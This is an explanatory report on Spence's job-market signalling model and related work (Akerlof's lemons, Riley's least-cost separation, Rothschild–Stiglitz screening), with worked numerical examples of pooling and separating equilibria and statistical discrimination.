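# Spence's job-market signalling model and games in which agents prove or hide their type

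## Hidden quality and the terms needed to analyse it

A signalling game models an interaction between two parties, one of whom knows something the other wants to know. The informed party acts first, often spending money or effort to do so. The other party sees the action, infers something from it and responds. The best-known version comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which education can reveal a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing, provided that able workers need less money or effort to get it. Spence shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, who had worked on related problems of unequal information.

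In Spence's model, an employer cannot see an applicant's ability before hiring. Hiring the applicant does not reveal it immediately, since the job may take months to learn and may need special training, and a contract may fix the wage in the meantime. Spence therefore treated hiring as an investment under uncertainty, like buying a lottery ticket. The employer has to guess at ability from what is visible, such as schooling, past jobs, age, sex and perhaps a criminal record.

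### How hidden quality can empty a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), published three years before Spence's model, analysed what can happen when buyers know only the average quality of the goods on sale. Its example was the used car. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. A buyer cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

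The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a survey that accompanied the prize, reduces the argument to two qualities. The following numbers illustrate it. Suppose half the used cars are good. A good car is worth 2,400 dollars to its owner and 3,000 to a buyer; a lemon is worth 1,000 to its owner and 1,500 to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But a buyer who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average value, 2,250 dollars, and at that price the owner of a good car would rather keep it. Buyers realise this and expect only lemons to be on offer, so the price settles between 1,000 and 1,500 dollars. Each unsold good car represents a lost gain of 600 dollars, even though everyone has acted sensibly.

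Whether the market collapses depends on the valuations and the share of lemons. If only a fifth of the cars were lemons, the average value would be 2,700 dollars and the good cars would stay on the market. With these valuations, good cars leave the market when more than 40 per cent of the cars are lemons.

Akerlof also gave an example in which nothing sells. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. This is less than *p* at any positive price. At 1.5, for instance, the cars on offer are worth 1.125 to buyers on average. If the price falls to 1.125, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the remaining cars are worth about 0.84 to buyers on average. Each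 further cut has the same effect, so the price falls towards zero.

Akerlof also worked out the case in which owners know as little as buyers. The cars then sell, with a gain of half a unit of value per car if buyers can afford them all. The harm in his example therefore comes from the difference in what the two sides know, not from ignorance itself. The market's collapse also depends on buyers valuing cars at only one and a half times what owners do. If they valued them at more than twice as much, cars would still trade. He acknowledged that he chose cars because they are easy to picture, not for realism.

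Akerlof's evidence from real markets was suggestive at best. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 per cent of those over 65. He read this as an example of the lemons problem, since higher premiums drive away the healthy first and leave the insurer with worse and worse risks. But he also pointed out that most Americans with medical insurance had it through group schemes, which usually required a job, so retirement alone would account for part of the drop.

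The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants are able and worth 40 dollars an hour to an employer, that the other 60 are worth 20, and that employers pay what they expect an applicant to be worth. Employers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they offer everyone 28 dollars. If able people can make 32 dollars working for themselves, they will do so, leaving employers with the less able at 20. This is the labour-market version of the collapse that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes. If able people have no such alternative, they stay, but each earns 12 dollars an hour less than the work is worth. In both cases, able people would pay something to have employers recognise their ability.

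Akerlof wrote that schools must certify talent before a company can afford to use it. He listed diplomas alongside guarantees, brand names and professional licences as institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality, but he did not explain why a diploma should be believable.

### Why a free claim persuades nobody

Able applicants cannot solve the problem just by saying that they are able. If employers believed them and paid 40 dollars an hour to anyone who made the claim, a less able applicant could double his wage by making it too. All 60 less able applicants would do so, and the people claiming ability would be the same mixture as the whole pool. An employer who kept paying 40 dollars would lose 12 dollars an hour on the average hire, so employers would soon ignore the claim and go back to offering 28.

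Economists call this kind of message *cheap talk*. It costs the same, usually nothing, whatever the speaker's true situation, and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want accurate information to pass, as when two friends trying to find each other in a railway station say where they are standing. *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (Spence, 2001) notes that signals are uncomplicated in such cases, but that incentives in markets with hidden quality usually do not line up that well. An able applicant and an employer both want the employer to recognise the applicant's ability, but a less able applicant wants to be taken for an able one and can use the same words.

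Reputation can deter false claims by people who will be making claims for years, but Spence deliberately set that possibility aside. His markets contain many applicants, each of whom appears too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal has to make their claims credible instead.

### Types, beliefs and Bayes' rule

In game theory, the *sender* is the player who knows the hidden fact and chooses what to show, and the *receiver* is the player who sees what the sender shows and responds. In the example, the applicant is the sender and the employer is the receiver, who responds with a wage offer. The hidden fact is the sender's *type*, which here is either able or less able. A *signal* is an observable feature that the sender can change with some effort or expense, such as a certificate. Chance determines the sender's type, the sender picks a signal, and the receiver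 responds without having seen the type. What each player gets can depend on the type, the signal and the response.

Before any signal arrives the receiver holds a *prior*, a probability for each type. In the example the prior probability that an applicant is able is 0.4. After seeing the signal the receiver holds a *posterior*, the revised probability. Bayes' rule gives the revision. Suppose that all 40 able applicants hold a certain certificate and that 15 of the 60 less able ones, a quarter of them, hold it too. Of the 55 people with the certificate 40 are able, so

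P(able | certificate) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

The numerator is the chance of meeting an applicant who is both able and certified, and the denominator is the chance of meeting a certified applicant of either type. An employer who reasons this way offers certificate holders about $34.50 an hour and everyone else $20, because nobody in this pool without the certificate is able.

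The calculation uses only how often each type obtains the certificate, not what the certificate contains. If every less able applicant also had one, the posterior would equal the prior of 0.4, and employers would learn nothing from it. If none of them had one, the posterior would be 1. But how many people of each type get a certificate depends on the wage it brings, the wage depends on what employers believe about certificate holders, and that belief, if it is accurate, depends on how many people of each type got one. In an equilibrium, these choices, wages and beliefs are consistent with one another.

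### Equilibrium, and signals that nobody sends

The usual solution for such games is the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It specifies a signal for each type of sender, the receiver's response to each possible signal, and the receiver's belief about the sender's type after each possible signal. No type of sender can do better by sending a different signal, given the receiver's responses. The receiver can do no better than the specified response, given those beliefs, even after a signal the receiver does not expect to see. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

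Bayes' rule determines what the receiver should believe after an on-path signal, meaning one that at least one type sends in the equilibrium. An *off-path* signal is one that no type sends. For such a signal, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the definition of equilibrium allows the receiver to believe anything.

This freedom has large effects. Suppose that every applicant wears a suit to the interview, at a cost equivalent to 2 dollars an hour. The suit distinguishes nobody, so employers pay everyone 28 dollars an hour and applicants keep 26 after the cost of the suit. If employers would take jeans as a mark of low ability and offer 20, nobody will wear them, and employers will never meet an able applicant in jeans who might change their minds. If employers would instead read nothing into jeans and offer 28, everyone would leave the suit at home. The two cases differ only in what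 employers believe about applicants in jeans, and in the first case that belief sustains a wasteful custom even though nobody ever wears jeans. Much of the theory after Spence is an argument over which beliefs of this sort are reasonable.

Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns:

- In a *separating equilibrium* each type sends a different signal, so the signal reveals the type. All the able applicants hold the certificate, none of the others do, and the wages are 40 and 20.
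- In a *pooling equilibrium* all types send the same signal and the receiver is left with the prior. The applicants in suits are an example, and they show that pooling need not be cheap.
- In a *semi-separating equilibrium* some type randomises between signals, so that the signal reveals the type only in part.

The pool in which a quarter of the less able hold the certificate could be a semi-separating equilibrium, but only if the certificate cost a less able applicant about 14.50 dollars an hour. People randomise between two options only when they are indifferent between them, and the certificate raises the wage by that amount, from 20 dollars to about 34.50. If it cost less, more of the less able would get it, and the wage for holders would fall. Individuals don't have to choose at random, since it is enough that a quarter of a large group gets the certificate and the rest do not.

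These terms came into general use after 1973, and Spence's paper uses few of them. Spence wrote of "groups" where later authors write of "types", and he defined equilibrium through what employers learn from experience. Employers start with beliefs about what education indicates and set wages based on them. Applicants respond to those wages, and employers then hire, learn how productive the new hires are, and adjust their beliefs. Spence called beliefs self-confirming if a round of this process did not contradict them. The later definition of equilibrium leaves out this repeated hiring and learning.

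Spence is less careful about signals that nobody sends. In his MIT lecture notes, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, David Autor remarks that game theory was still in its infancy when Spence wrote and that the paper is untidy on this point. Spence had noticed the issue, though. He observed that if no applicant chooses a given level of education, no data can contradict the employer's view of it, and he accepted such views as confirmed in a "somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense". Later theorists were less willing to accept them. This report uses their vocabulary instead of Spence's from here on, even for work older than the terms, because it makes the disagreement easier to see.

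### Signals and indices

In his 1973 paper, Spence distinguished observable features that an applicant can change by spending money or effort, such as education, from those the applicant cannot change. He called a feature of the second kind an *index*, and his main examples were race and sex. Age is also an index because, although it changes, the applicant cannot control it. A criminal record is an index too, once the events are in the past.

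An index can still change an employer's beliefs. Akerlof argued that employers might turn away members of a minority without any prejudice, because they used race as a rough statistic for schooling and background. He also argued that when employers judge a person by the group average, the reward for extra training goes mostly to the group, so the individual has little reason to train. If employers start paying more for a signal such as a certificate, more people will get one, and it may become less informative. People cannot respond this way to higher pay for an index such as age.

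Whether an attribute is a signal or an index depends partly on how much it costs to acquire. Spence gives the example of owning a house, which a bank may take as a good sign in a borrower. A person could buy a house to impress the bank, but nobody does because it would cost far more than the loan could bring. The bank can therefore treat home ownership as an index.

Spence took the terms "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* dealt with how states judge one another's intentions. Spence said his usage was close enough to Jervis's to justify the borrowing, but the two look further apart in Jack Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*. Snyder describes Jervis's signals as statements of intention made "on the cheap", and his indices as behaviour too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake.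 He equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. On that reading, a diplomat's assurance is a signal in Jervis's sense and cheap talk in the modern one, while an expensive degree, Spence's leading example of a signal, is closer to Jervis's idea of an index. Economists have followed Spence in calling a feature a signal if the sender can change it and an index if not. How hard a signal is to fake is a separate question, which depends on what it costs each type.

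## Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal

In his 1973 paper, Spence used a small numerical example to show how the cost of education can make it a credible sign of ability. The population has two groups of workers. The less able, Group I, make up a share q₁ of the population and each produce output worth 1 to an employer, while the able, Group II, each produce 2. Before looking for work, anyone can acquire education, measured in units that reflect both the level reached and how well the student did. Acquiring y units costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2, counting time and mental strain as well as fees.

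Education in the example does not raise output. Employers offer each applicant a wage equal to the output they expect from someone with that much education. Workers choose the amount of education that maximizes their wage minus its cost.

Spence's example has only one employer, who would have little reason to pay workers everything they produce. Later versions give employers a reason to do so. In Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* (2005), two employers bid for one worker, which drives their profits to zero. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) keeps a single firm but penalises it by the square of the gap between the wage and the worker's productivity, so its best offer is a wage equal to the productivity it expects.

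If a unit of output is worth 20 dollars an hour and q₁ is 0.6, the pool of applicants is the same as before, with 60 worth 20 dollars an hour and 40 worth 40. An employer who learns nothing about individuals pays the average, q₁ × 1 + (1 − q₁) × 2 = 2 − q₁, which is 1.4 units, or 28 dollars an hour.

### The two incentive constraints

Suppose employers believe that everyone with at least y* units of education is able and that everyone with less is not. They then pay 2 to applicants who reach y* and 1 to those who don't. Education is costly and raises the wage only at y*, so each worker chooses either no education or exactly y*.

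The employers' belief is correct only if the less able choose none and the able choose y*. This gives two *incentive constraints*, conditions under which each type prefers its own signal to the other type's:

- A less able worker earns 1 without education and would keep 2 − y* with it. Staying out is better if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- An able worker keeps 2 − y*/2 with education and earns 1 without it. Studying is better if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

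Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types. At y* = 1.5, for instance, education raises either worker's wage from 1 to 2, but it costs the less able worker 1.5 and the able worker 0.75. The less able worker would net only 0.5 by studying, so he accepts the wage of 1. The able worker studies because he nets 1.25.

Any y* between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, so the example has infinitely many. Later theorists had to argue for the one with the least education, y* = 1. Spence wrote the constraints as strict inequalities, which exclude y* = 1 because a less able worker is then indifferent between studying and not studying. The later definition of equilibrium allows it if all less able workers choose not to study.

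Neither constraint includes q₁, the share of less able workers, so the same thresholds separate the types whether that share is 1% or 99%.

Education also works as a signal regardless of what anyone thinks it is for. An applicant may study only because educated people earn more, without thinking of it as a signal. Autor adds that employers could learn that education is useless and still have no reason to change the wages they pay, as long as educated workers produce 2 and uneducated workers produce 1.

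### Why the cost must fall with ability

Now let a unit of education cost a₁ for the less able and a₂ for the able. The constraints become 1 > 2 − a₁y* and 2 − a₂y* > 1, and together they require

1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂.

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, restated this for any two productivities f₁ and f₂, with unit costs c₁ and c₂ and a threshold e*:

(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂.

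Each end of the range is the most education one type would buy to get the raise, which equals the raise divided by that type's cost per unit. The threshold has to be more than the less able would buy and less than the able would. If both types face the same cost, the two ends coincide and no threshold can separate the types. If education costs the able more, the less able would meet any threshold that the able would.

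This is the *single-crossing condition* for two types, under which an extra unit of the signal always costs the higher type less than the lower type. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical one. A worker's indifference curve joins the combinations of education and wage that the worker finds equally good. In the example, these curves are straight lines with a slope of 1 for the less able and 1/2 for the able, because that is the raise each type needs for one more unit of education. Since the slopes differ, a line for one type crosses a line for the other only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces a closely related condition to the economist James Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax, and economists often call it the Mirrlees–Spence condition.

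The condition has a consequence that holds whatever wages employers offer. Say the less able choose education y_L at wage w_L and the able choose y_H at wage w_H. If neither type wants to switch,

w_L − a₁y_L ≥ w_H − a₁y_H

w_H − a₂y_H ≥ w_L − a₂y_L.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the wages and leaves (a₁ − a₂)(y_H − y_L) ≥ 0. Since a₁ is larger than a₂, more able workers never get less education than less able workers.

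Education can separate the types only if each additional unit costs the able less; a lower total cost is not enough. Suppose every unit costs both types the same, but a foundation gives each able person a fixed sum whether or not that person studies. The grant makes the able better off at every level of education, but it does not change the cost of reaching y*, so education still cannot separate them from the less able. A grant to the able for each unit completed would make separation possible, because it lowers a₂, their cost per unit.

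Autor suggests two reasons why the condition might hold for schooling. People who are good at studying dislike it less, and merit scholarships make schooling cheaper for them. But Spence pointed out that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of productive ability and not with another, so the same diploma can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. He later worried about talented people whose schooling is expensive for reasons unrelated to talent, such as family income. In his 1981 model, these people may study much less than they would if employers could see their ability, and employers pay them as if their ability were ordinary.

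Rasmusen notes that education would separate able people from less able ones even if the able got it free or enjoyed it, as long as it cost the less able enough to deter them. Able people who enjoyed education would pursue it for its own sake, and employers would learn their type without anyone trying to signal.

### Why a difference in cost may not be enough

Even when education costs able workers less, it separates them from less able workers only if a level of education in the right range is available. Spence illustrates this by keeping the original costs but supposing that education comes only in lumps of 1 and 3 units. Three units cost an able worker 1.5, which is more than the raise of 1, so no one buys them. One unit costs a less able worker exactly 1, the same as the raise, so nothing deters him from buying it too.

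The illustration depends on what less able workers choose at one unit, where they are indifferent. If they all declined, one unit would separate the types. If the first lump were 0.9 units instead, separation would certainly fail, because a less able worker who acquired it would keep 1.1 after its cost, more than the 1 he earns without it.

Rasmusen gives an example of the same problem, in which the able are too productive for the available signal to separate the types. A worker of ability a produces a, and the only course on offer costs him 8/a. When the two abilities are 2 and 5.5, a less able worker who took the course to earn 5.5 would keep 1.5. He does better with his own wage of 2, so the types separate. If the higher ability rises to 12, the course would leave him with 8, so he takes it and separation breaks down. The types now differ more in both ability and the cost of the course,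 but the wage gain from passing as able has risen from 3.5 to 10, while the course still costs the less able worker 4. A course at least two and a half times as long would deter the less able and restore separation, provided it was no more than fifteen times as long, the most the able would accept.

### The feedback loop of hiring and belief

In Spence's account, the employers' belief about y* comes from the loop of beliefs, wages, education choices and hiring results.

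Employers' beliefs are self-confirming if a trip round this loop does not contradict them. The loop turns one set of beliefs into the next, and an equilibrium is a set that it leaves unchanged, known mathematically as a fixed point. Spence could have defined equilibrium through wages or education choices instead, since in equilibrium they repeat too. He preferred beliefs because employers remain in the market while applicants pass through it.

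What employers observe after hiring confirms their beliefs at y* = 1.5. They pay 2 to people with 1.5 units of education, who produce 2, and 1 to people with none, who produce 1.

Employers' beliefs are not confirmed when the education threshold lies outside the range from 1 to 2. Suppose q₁, the share of less able workers, is 0.6 and employers start with a threshold of 2.5. Reaching it would leave an able worker with only 0.75 after the cost of education, less than the wage of 1 for uneducated workers, so nobody studies. Employers expected uneducated workers to produce 1, but they find an average of 1.4 and raise the wage to match. Studying is now even less attractive, so the market settles with no education.

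A threshold of 0.5 produces a cycle instead. At first the wage of 2 attracts everyone, since a less able worker keeps 1.5 after paying for 0.5 units. Employers find that these educated workers produce 1.4 on average and cut their wage to 1.4. The less able would then keep 0.9, so they stop studying, while the able keep 1.15 and continue. Every educated worker now produces 2, so employers raise the wage back to 2 and the less able return. The cycle repeats indefinitely if employers look only at the latest group of hires.

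The same threshold does have an equilibrium, at a wage of 1.5. The raise of 0.5 then exactly equals a less able worker's cost of studying. If two-thirds of the less able study, they make up 40 of every 100 applicants, the same number as the able. Half of the educated are then able, so their average output is 1.5, which matches the wage. This is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which education raises the probability that an applicant is able from 0.4 to 0.5.

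### Equilibria in which education reveals nothing

Spence also found self-confirming beliefs under which both types behave alike. In one case, nobody studies. Employers treat people below y* as a random draw from the population and pay them 2 − q₁. They believe that anyone at or above y* is able and would pay that person 2. An able worker would study if 2 − y*/2 > 2 − q₁, which means y* < 2q₁. A less able worker would study only if y* < q₁. So if y* is above 2q₁, neither type studies, and employers find that the average worker produces 2 − q₁, as they expected.

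With q₁ at 0.6, any threshold above 1.2 has this effect. A threshold of 1.3 is therefore consistent with two different markets. If employers expect people without education to produce 1, the able study and the types separate, but if employers expect them to produce 1.4, nobody studies. Employers in both markets believe the same thing about people with 1.3 units of education and differ only about people with less.

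Less extreme beliefs among employers also lead to a market without education. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes employers who think they can't infer productivity from education, and so offer everyone a wage based on average productivity. Nobody gets an education because it wouldn't raise their wage.

In the other pooling equilibrium everyone studies to no purpose. Employers believe that people below y* are less able and pay them 1. They regard people at or above y* as a random draw and pay them 2 − q₁. A less able worker studies if

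2 − q₁ − y* > 1, which means y* < 1 − q₁.

An able worker would study for any threshold below 2(1 − q₁), twice the less able worker's limit of 1 − q₁, so whether both types study depends on the less able worker's limit. If y* is below 1 − q₁, both types acquire y*, and employers find that educated workers produce 2 − q₁ on average, as they expected.

When q₁ is 0.6, this happens at any threshold below 0.4. If employers ask for 0.3 units, everyone complies and earns 1.4, the same wage they would have earned if nobody had studied. A less able worker is left with 1.1 and an able one with 1.25. Either would do even worse by applying without the qualification, because employers would then offer that worker a wage of only 1.

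This equilibrium can exist even if education costs able workers as much as everyone else. If y units of education cost everyone y, education could never separate the types, but everyone would still study enough to meet any threshold below 1 − q₁. A job requirement can therefore last even though employers learn nothing from it and the training has no use.

### Beliefs that hiring never tests

When everyone acquires 0.3 units of education, employers are wrong to believe that people without education would produce only 1. If a few people went without education by accident, they would be a random draw from the population and would produce 1.4 on average. Employers never find this out, because the low wage they would offer keeps everyone in school. Spence accepted such beliefs because no data contradict them.

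The separating equilibria also depend on untested beliefs. With a threshold of 1.5, employers would pay 1 to someone with 1.2 units of education. A less able worker would not acquire 1.2 units even for a wage of 2, since he would keep 0.8 instead of the 1 he gets with no education. An able worker would, because he would keep 1.4 instead of 1.25. But employers don't offer 2 for 1.2 units, so nobody acquires that amount, and employers never see how productive such a person would be.

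To find all the equilibria of a signalling game, theorists often assume that employers take anyone with an off-path level of education to be the lowest type. This belief makes departures from the equilibrium as unrewarding as possible, so an equilibrium that fails under it would fail under any other. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) applies the method to a model with a continuous range of types. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* points out that separating equilibria with identical behaviour can still differ in their off-path beliefs.

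Rasmusen considers a small chance, one in a thousand, that a worker of either type is unable to buy education. In the market where everyone acquires 0.3 units, this would make the equilibrium collapse. Employers would meet some uneducated workers, discover that they produce 1.4 on average and start paying them 1.4. The other workers could then drop their useless education without losing anything.

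He also considers accidents in the opposite direction, in which one worker in a thousand receives education free, regardless of ability. If nobody else studies, employers find that educated workers are no more productive than the rest. This supports the view that education reveals nothing about ability, so the market without education survives. In both cases accidents are equally common among the able and the less able. Employers would learn something different if, say, only able people received free education.

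Employers' beliefs can also keep people out of a market. If employers in one trade expect little from a group and offer it low wages, its members may all go into another trade, and the employers will have no experience that could change their minds. Spence mentioned this possibility but could not represent it in an example with one employer and one market.

### Who gains from signalling

If education could not serve as a signal, everyone would earn the average productivity, 2 − q₁. Compared with this, separation always lowers the wage of the less able to 1, a loss of 1 − q₁, because employers no longer pay them an average that includes more productive workers.

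The able gain a higher wage but have to pay for education. They come out ahead only if

2 − y*/2 > 2 − q₁, which means y* < 2q₁.

Since y* must be more than 1, a separating equilibrium can benefit the able only if q₁ is more than one half, which means they must be a minority. If the two types are equally common, everyone earns 1.5 without signalling. With signalling, the less able earn 1 and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for education, so both types would prefer a market without it.

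With general costs, the able gain if y* is below q₁/a₂, and separation requires y* to be above 1/a₁. Both conditions can hold only if q₁ > a₂/a₁. For example, if education costs the able a tenth of what it costs the less able, the able can benefit if more than a tenth of workers are less able. The benefit is never guaranteed, because some higher thresholds always separate the types but leave the able worse off than without signalling.

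Four of the equilibria for a pool in which q₁ is 0.6 compare as follows. All figures are wages after the cost of education.

| Equilibrium | Less able | Able | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody studies | 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Everyone acquires 0.3 units | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| The able acquire 1.1 units | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| The able acquire 1.9 units | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

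Total output is the same in every row, so the average falls by what people spend on education. Autor therefore ranks the market without education above any market with it. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.4 without improving the employers' information, which was already perfect, or affecting the less able.

The waste is most striking when almost everyone is able. If only one worker in a hundred is less able, everyone would earn 1.99 without signalling. In a separating equilibrium, able workers earn 2, but education costs each of them at least 0.5, so they keep at most 1.5. No able worker can escape this alone, because employers would assume that anyone who skipped the education was less able and pay them 1. Spence remarked that a large enough group might escape by agreeing to stop studying, since together they could change what employers observe.

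In a separating equilibrium, education looks productive to an outsider because educated workers produce and earn twice as much as the rest. Testing whether education is the cause would require knowing what a less able worker would produce after studying, but no less able worker in the market studies. Spence showed in 1981 that a market in which schooling raises output can have the same education levels, wages and outputs as one in which it only signals ability. In his example, the first market invests the right amount in schooling and the second invests too much.

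### When employers can use the information

All this waste depends on the assumption that employers use the information only to set wages. Spence acknowledged in 1973 that a society also has to match people to jobs, and that education may help. A fair assessment of signalling would compare it with other realistic ways of sorting people rather than with a world in which sorting has no value.

His 1981 chapter adds a second job, so that each type has one job it does well and one it does badly. For example, the less able might produce 1 in job A, the able 2 in job B, and either type only 0.5 in the wrong job. Education costs the same as before, and 60 per cent of workers are less able. If employers cannot distinguish the types, the best they can do is put everyone in job B, where average output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. If education separates the types, everyone goes to the right job and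 average output rises to 1.4. The able spend y*/2 each on education, which averages 0.2y* across all workers. Signalling therefore increases total net income if y* is below 1.5, and reduces it if y* is between 1.5 and 2.

Private incentives can also produce too little signalling. Spence considered two types of worker who are equally productive in their proper jobs. Output would rise if employers knew which job suited each worker, but both types earn the same once employers have placed them, so nobody will get an education just to show his type. Simply stating their type might be enough, though, because neither type gains by lying.

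Education can raise workers' output as well as signal their ability. Spence observed that if it is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will acquire a great deal of it, and it may no longer distinguish workers by ability.

### Equally able groups with different thresholds

The last part of the 1973 paper returns to indices, the features that applicants cannot change, and uses sex as its example. In this example, men and women have the same productivities, the same costs of education and the same share q₁ of less able workers. An employer therefore learns nothing about an applicant's productivity from knowing that she is a woman. One might expect equally able men and women to do equally well.

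Employers can see both sex and education, so they can form separate beliefs for each combination. One man's decision to study affects what employers learn about educated men, and so the wages of later men, but not what employers learn about women. The market therefore splits into two copies of the original example. Each copy needs only a threshold between 1 and 2, so the threshold for men can differ from the one for women.

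Spence's illustration sets the education threshold at 1.1 units for men and 1.9 for women. Education costs an able man 0.55 and an able woman 0.95, leaving him with 1.45 and her with 1.05. Less able men and women both earn 1. Employers who check their records find no mistake, because every man hired with 1.1 units and every woman hired with 1.9 produces 2, while everyone without education produces 1. If only able women acquired 1.1 units, they would be as productive as men with 1.1. But employers would pay a woman with 1.1 units only 1, so none applies with that amount, and the difference can continue indefinitely.

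This mechanism can operate even if the groups do not differ in anything employers care about and employers are not prejudiced. By contrast, when employers use race or sex as a rough guide to schooling and background, the groups do differ on average in something relevant. In Spence's model, a past difference in how much education men and women acquired is enough to give them different returns to education later, and the loop can preserve the gap after its original cause has gone. Spence called the disadvantaged group's position a "lower level equilibrium trap".

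The two groups can even be in different kinds of equilibrium. Suppose able men signal with 1.3 units of education while no woman studies, and q₁ is again 0.6. All women earn 1.4, so less able women earn more than less able men, who receive 1. Able women earn less than able men, who receive 2, but are slightly better off because the men keep only 1.35 after paying for their education. An observer who saw that women have less education and earn less than the educated men might conclude that lack of education keeps women's productivity down. That would be wrong in this market, since education affects nobody's productivity. Enforcing a law against paying men and women differently would remove the wage gap.

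In some other economists' models, unequal treatment does create a difference in productivity. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys a line of these models that follows Kenneth Arrow's 1973 work. Workers choose whether to become skilled, and the cost of doing so has the same distribution in every group. If one group expects a smaller reward for skill, fewer of its members acquire it, and employers who expected less of that group turn out to be right. In Spence's example, the able women are as productive as the able men throughout. An employer could discover this by offering a good wage to women with 1.2 units of education and seeing who came, but employers in his model learn only from the people they already hire and never experiment.

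## Competition among employers and the cheapest separating signal, 1975–1979

In Spence's example, any education threshold between 1 and 2 separates the types, so the model does not predict how much education able workers will acquire. Between 1975 and 1979, economists showed that when employers compete for workers by trying new offers, only the separating equilibrium with the least education can survive. In some markets, competition eliminates that one too, leaving no equilibrium.

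### How competition lowers the threshold

Suppose the education threshold is 1.6 units. Able workers earn 2, spend 0.8 on education and keep 1.2, while less able workers earn 1 with no education. One employer then offers a wage of 1.9 to anyone with 1.2 units of education. An able worker would keep 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3, more than the current 1.2. A less able worker would keep only 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, less than the 1 available without education. The employer therefore hires only able workers and makes a profit of 0.1 on each.

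A rival can take those workers away by offering 1.95 for 1.1 units, which would leave an able worker with 1.4 and a less able one with 0.85. Employers can keep outbidding each other until the wage is 2 and the requirement is 1 unit. Able workers then keep 1.5, and employers make no profit.

If 60 per cent of workers are less able, the requirement will not fall further. An employer who asked for 0.9 units would have to pay more than 1.95 to attract able workers, who already keep 1.5. At that wage a less able worker would keep more than 1.05, so he would apply too. The new hires would produce 1.4 on average, so the employer would lose at least 0.55 per hire.

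The result is the *least-cost separating outcome*, the separating equilibrium with the least signalling. Less able workers get no education and a wage of 1, as they would if employers could see their ability. Able workers get just enough education to deter the less able from copying them, so their own cost of education doesn't affect how much they get. At exactly 1 unit, less able workers are indifferent between copying and not copying. An employer worried about this could ask for 1.01 units, which would cost an able worker only 0.005 more.

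The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits John Riley with showing, in *Competitive Signalling* (1975), that no other signalling equilibrium survives this kind of experiment with wages. Economists also call the surviving equilibrium the Riley outcome, a name that Nöldeke and van Damme (1990) trace to a paper he published in 1979. Game theorists in the 1980s defended the same outcome by restricting what employers may believe about unexpected signals.

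### Screening, in which employers move first

The employer who advertised a wage of 1.9 for 1.2 units of education moved before workers chose their education, which reverses the order of moves in a signalling game. This is called *screening*: the uninformed side offers a menu, and types sort themselves by what they choose. Riley (2001) points out in *Silver Signals*, a survey of the field, that early authors used "signalling" and "screening" almost interchangeably.

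The order of moves matters because a wage promised in advance doesn't depend on what employers would infer from a worker's education. In the signalling game, an education threshold of 1.6 units can persist if employers would take 1.2 units as a sign of low ability. In the screening game, the worker already has a wage offer of 1.9 for 1.2 units, so employers' beliefs about education levels that nobody chooses can't keep the threshold high.

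Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analysed how insurers screen customers when they do not know how likely each one is to have an accident. Suppose an accident costs 10,000 dollars and happens to 20 per cent of high-risk customers and 10 per cent of low-risk ones. Ignoring administrative costs, full cover costs an insurer an average of 2,000 dollars per high-risk customer and 1,000 per low-risk one. If insurers offered full cover at both prices, everyone would buy the cheaper policy and insurers would lose money. But insurers can limit the cheaper policy to part of the loss. Low-risk customers mind the limit less because they are less likely to have an accident. If the limit is strict enough, high-risk customers prefer to pay 2,000 dollars for full cover.

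A high-risk customer could defeat this arrangement by buying several limited policies, so Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that each customer buys only one. They defended the assumption by pointing out that many real policies are void if the customer holds another.

Rothschild and Stiglitz defined an equilibrium as a set of contracts in which no contract loses money and no firm could add one that would at least break even, given the contracts its rivals offer.

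Their analysis carries over to Spence's numbers if employers offer contracts that state a wage and an education requirement. No contract that both types accept can then be an equilibrium. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers are less able and everyone earns the average output of 1.4 with no education. A rival offers 1.6 for 0.3 units. An able worker would net 1.45 by moving and a less able one only 1.3, so only the able move. The rival makes 0.4 on each of them, and the first employer is left paying 1.4 to workers who produce 1. A rival can break any other shared contract by asking for slightly more education and offering a raise between 0.5 per extra unit, which the able need, and 1, which the less able need.

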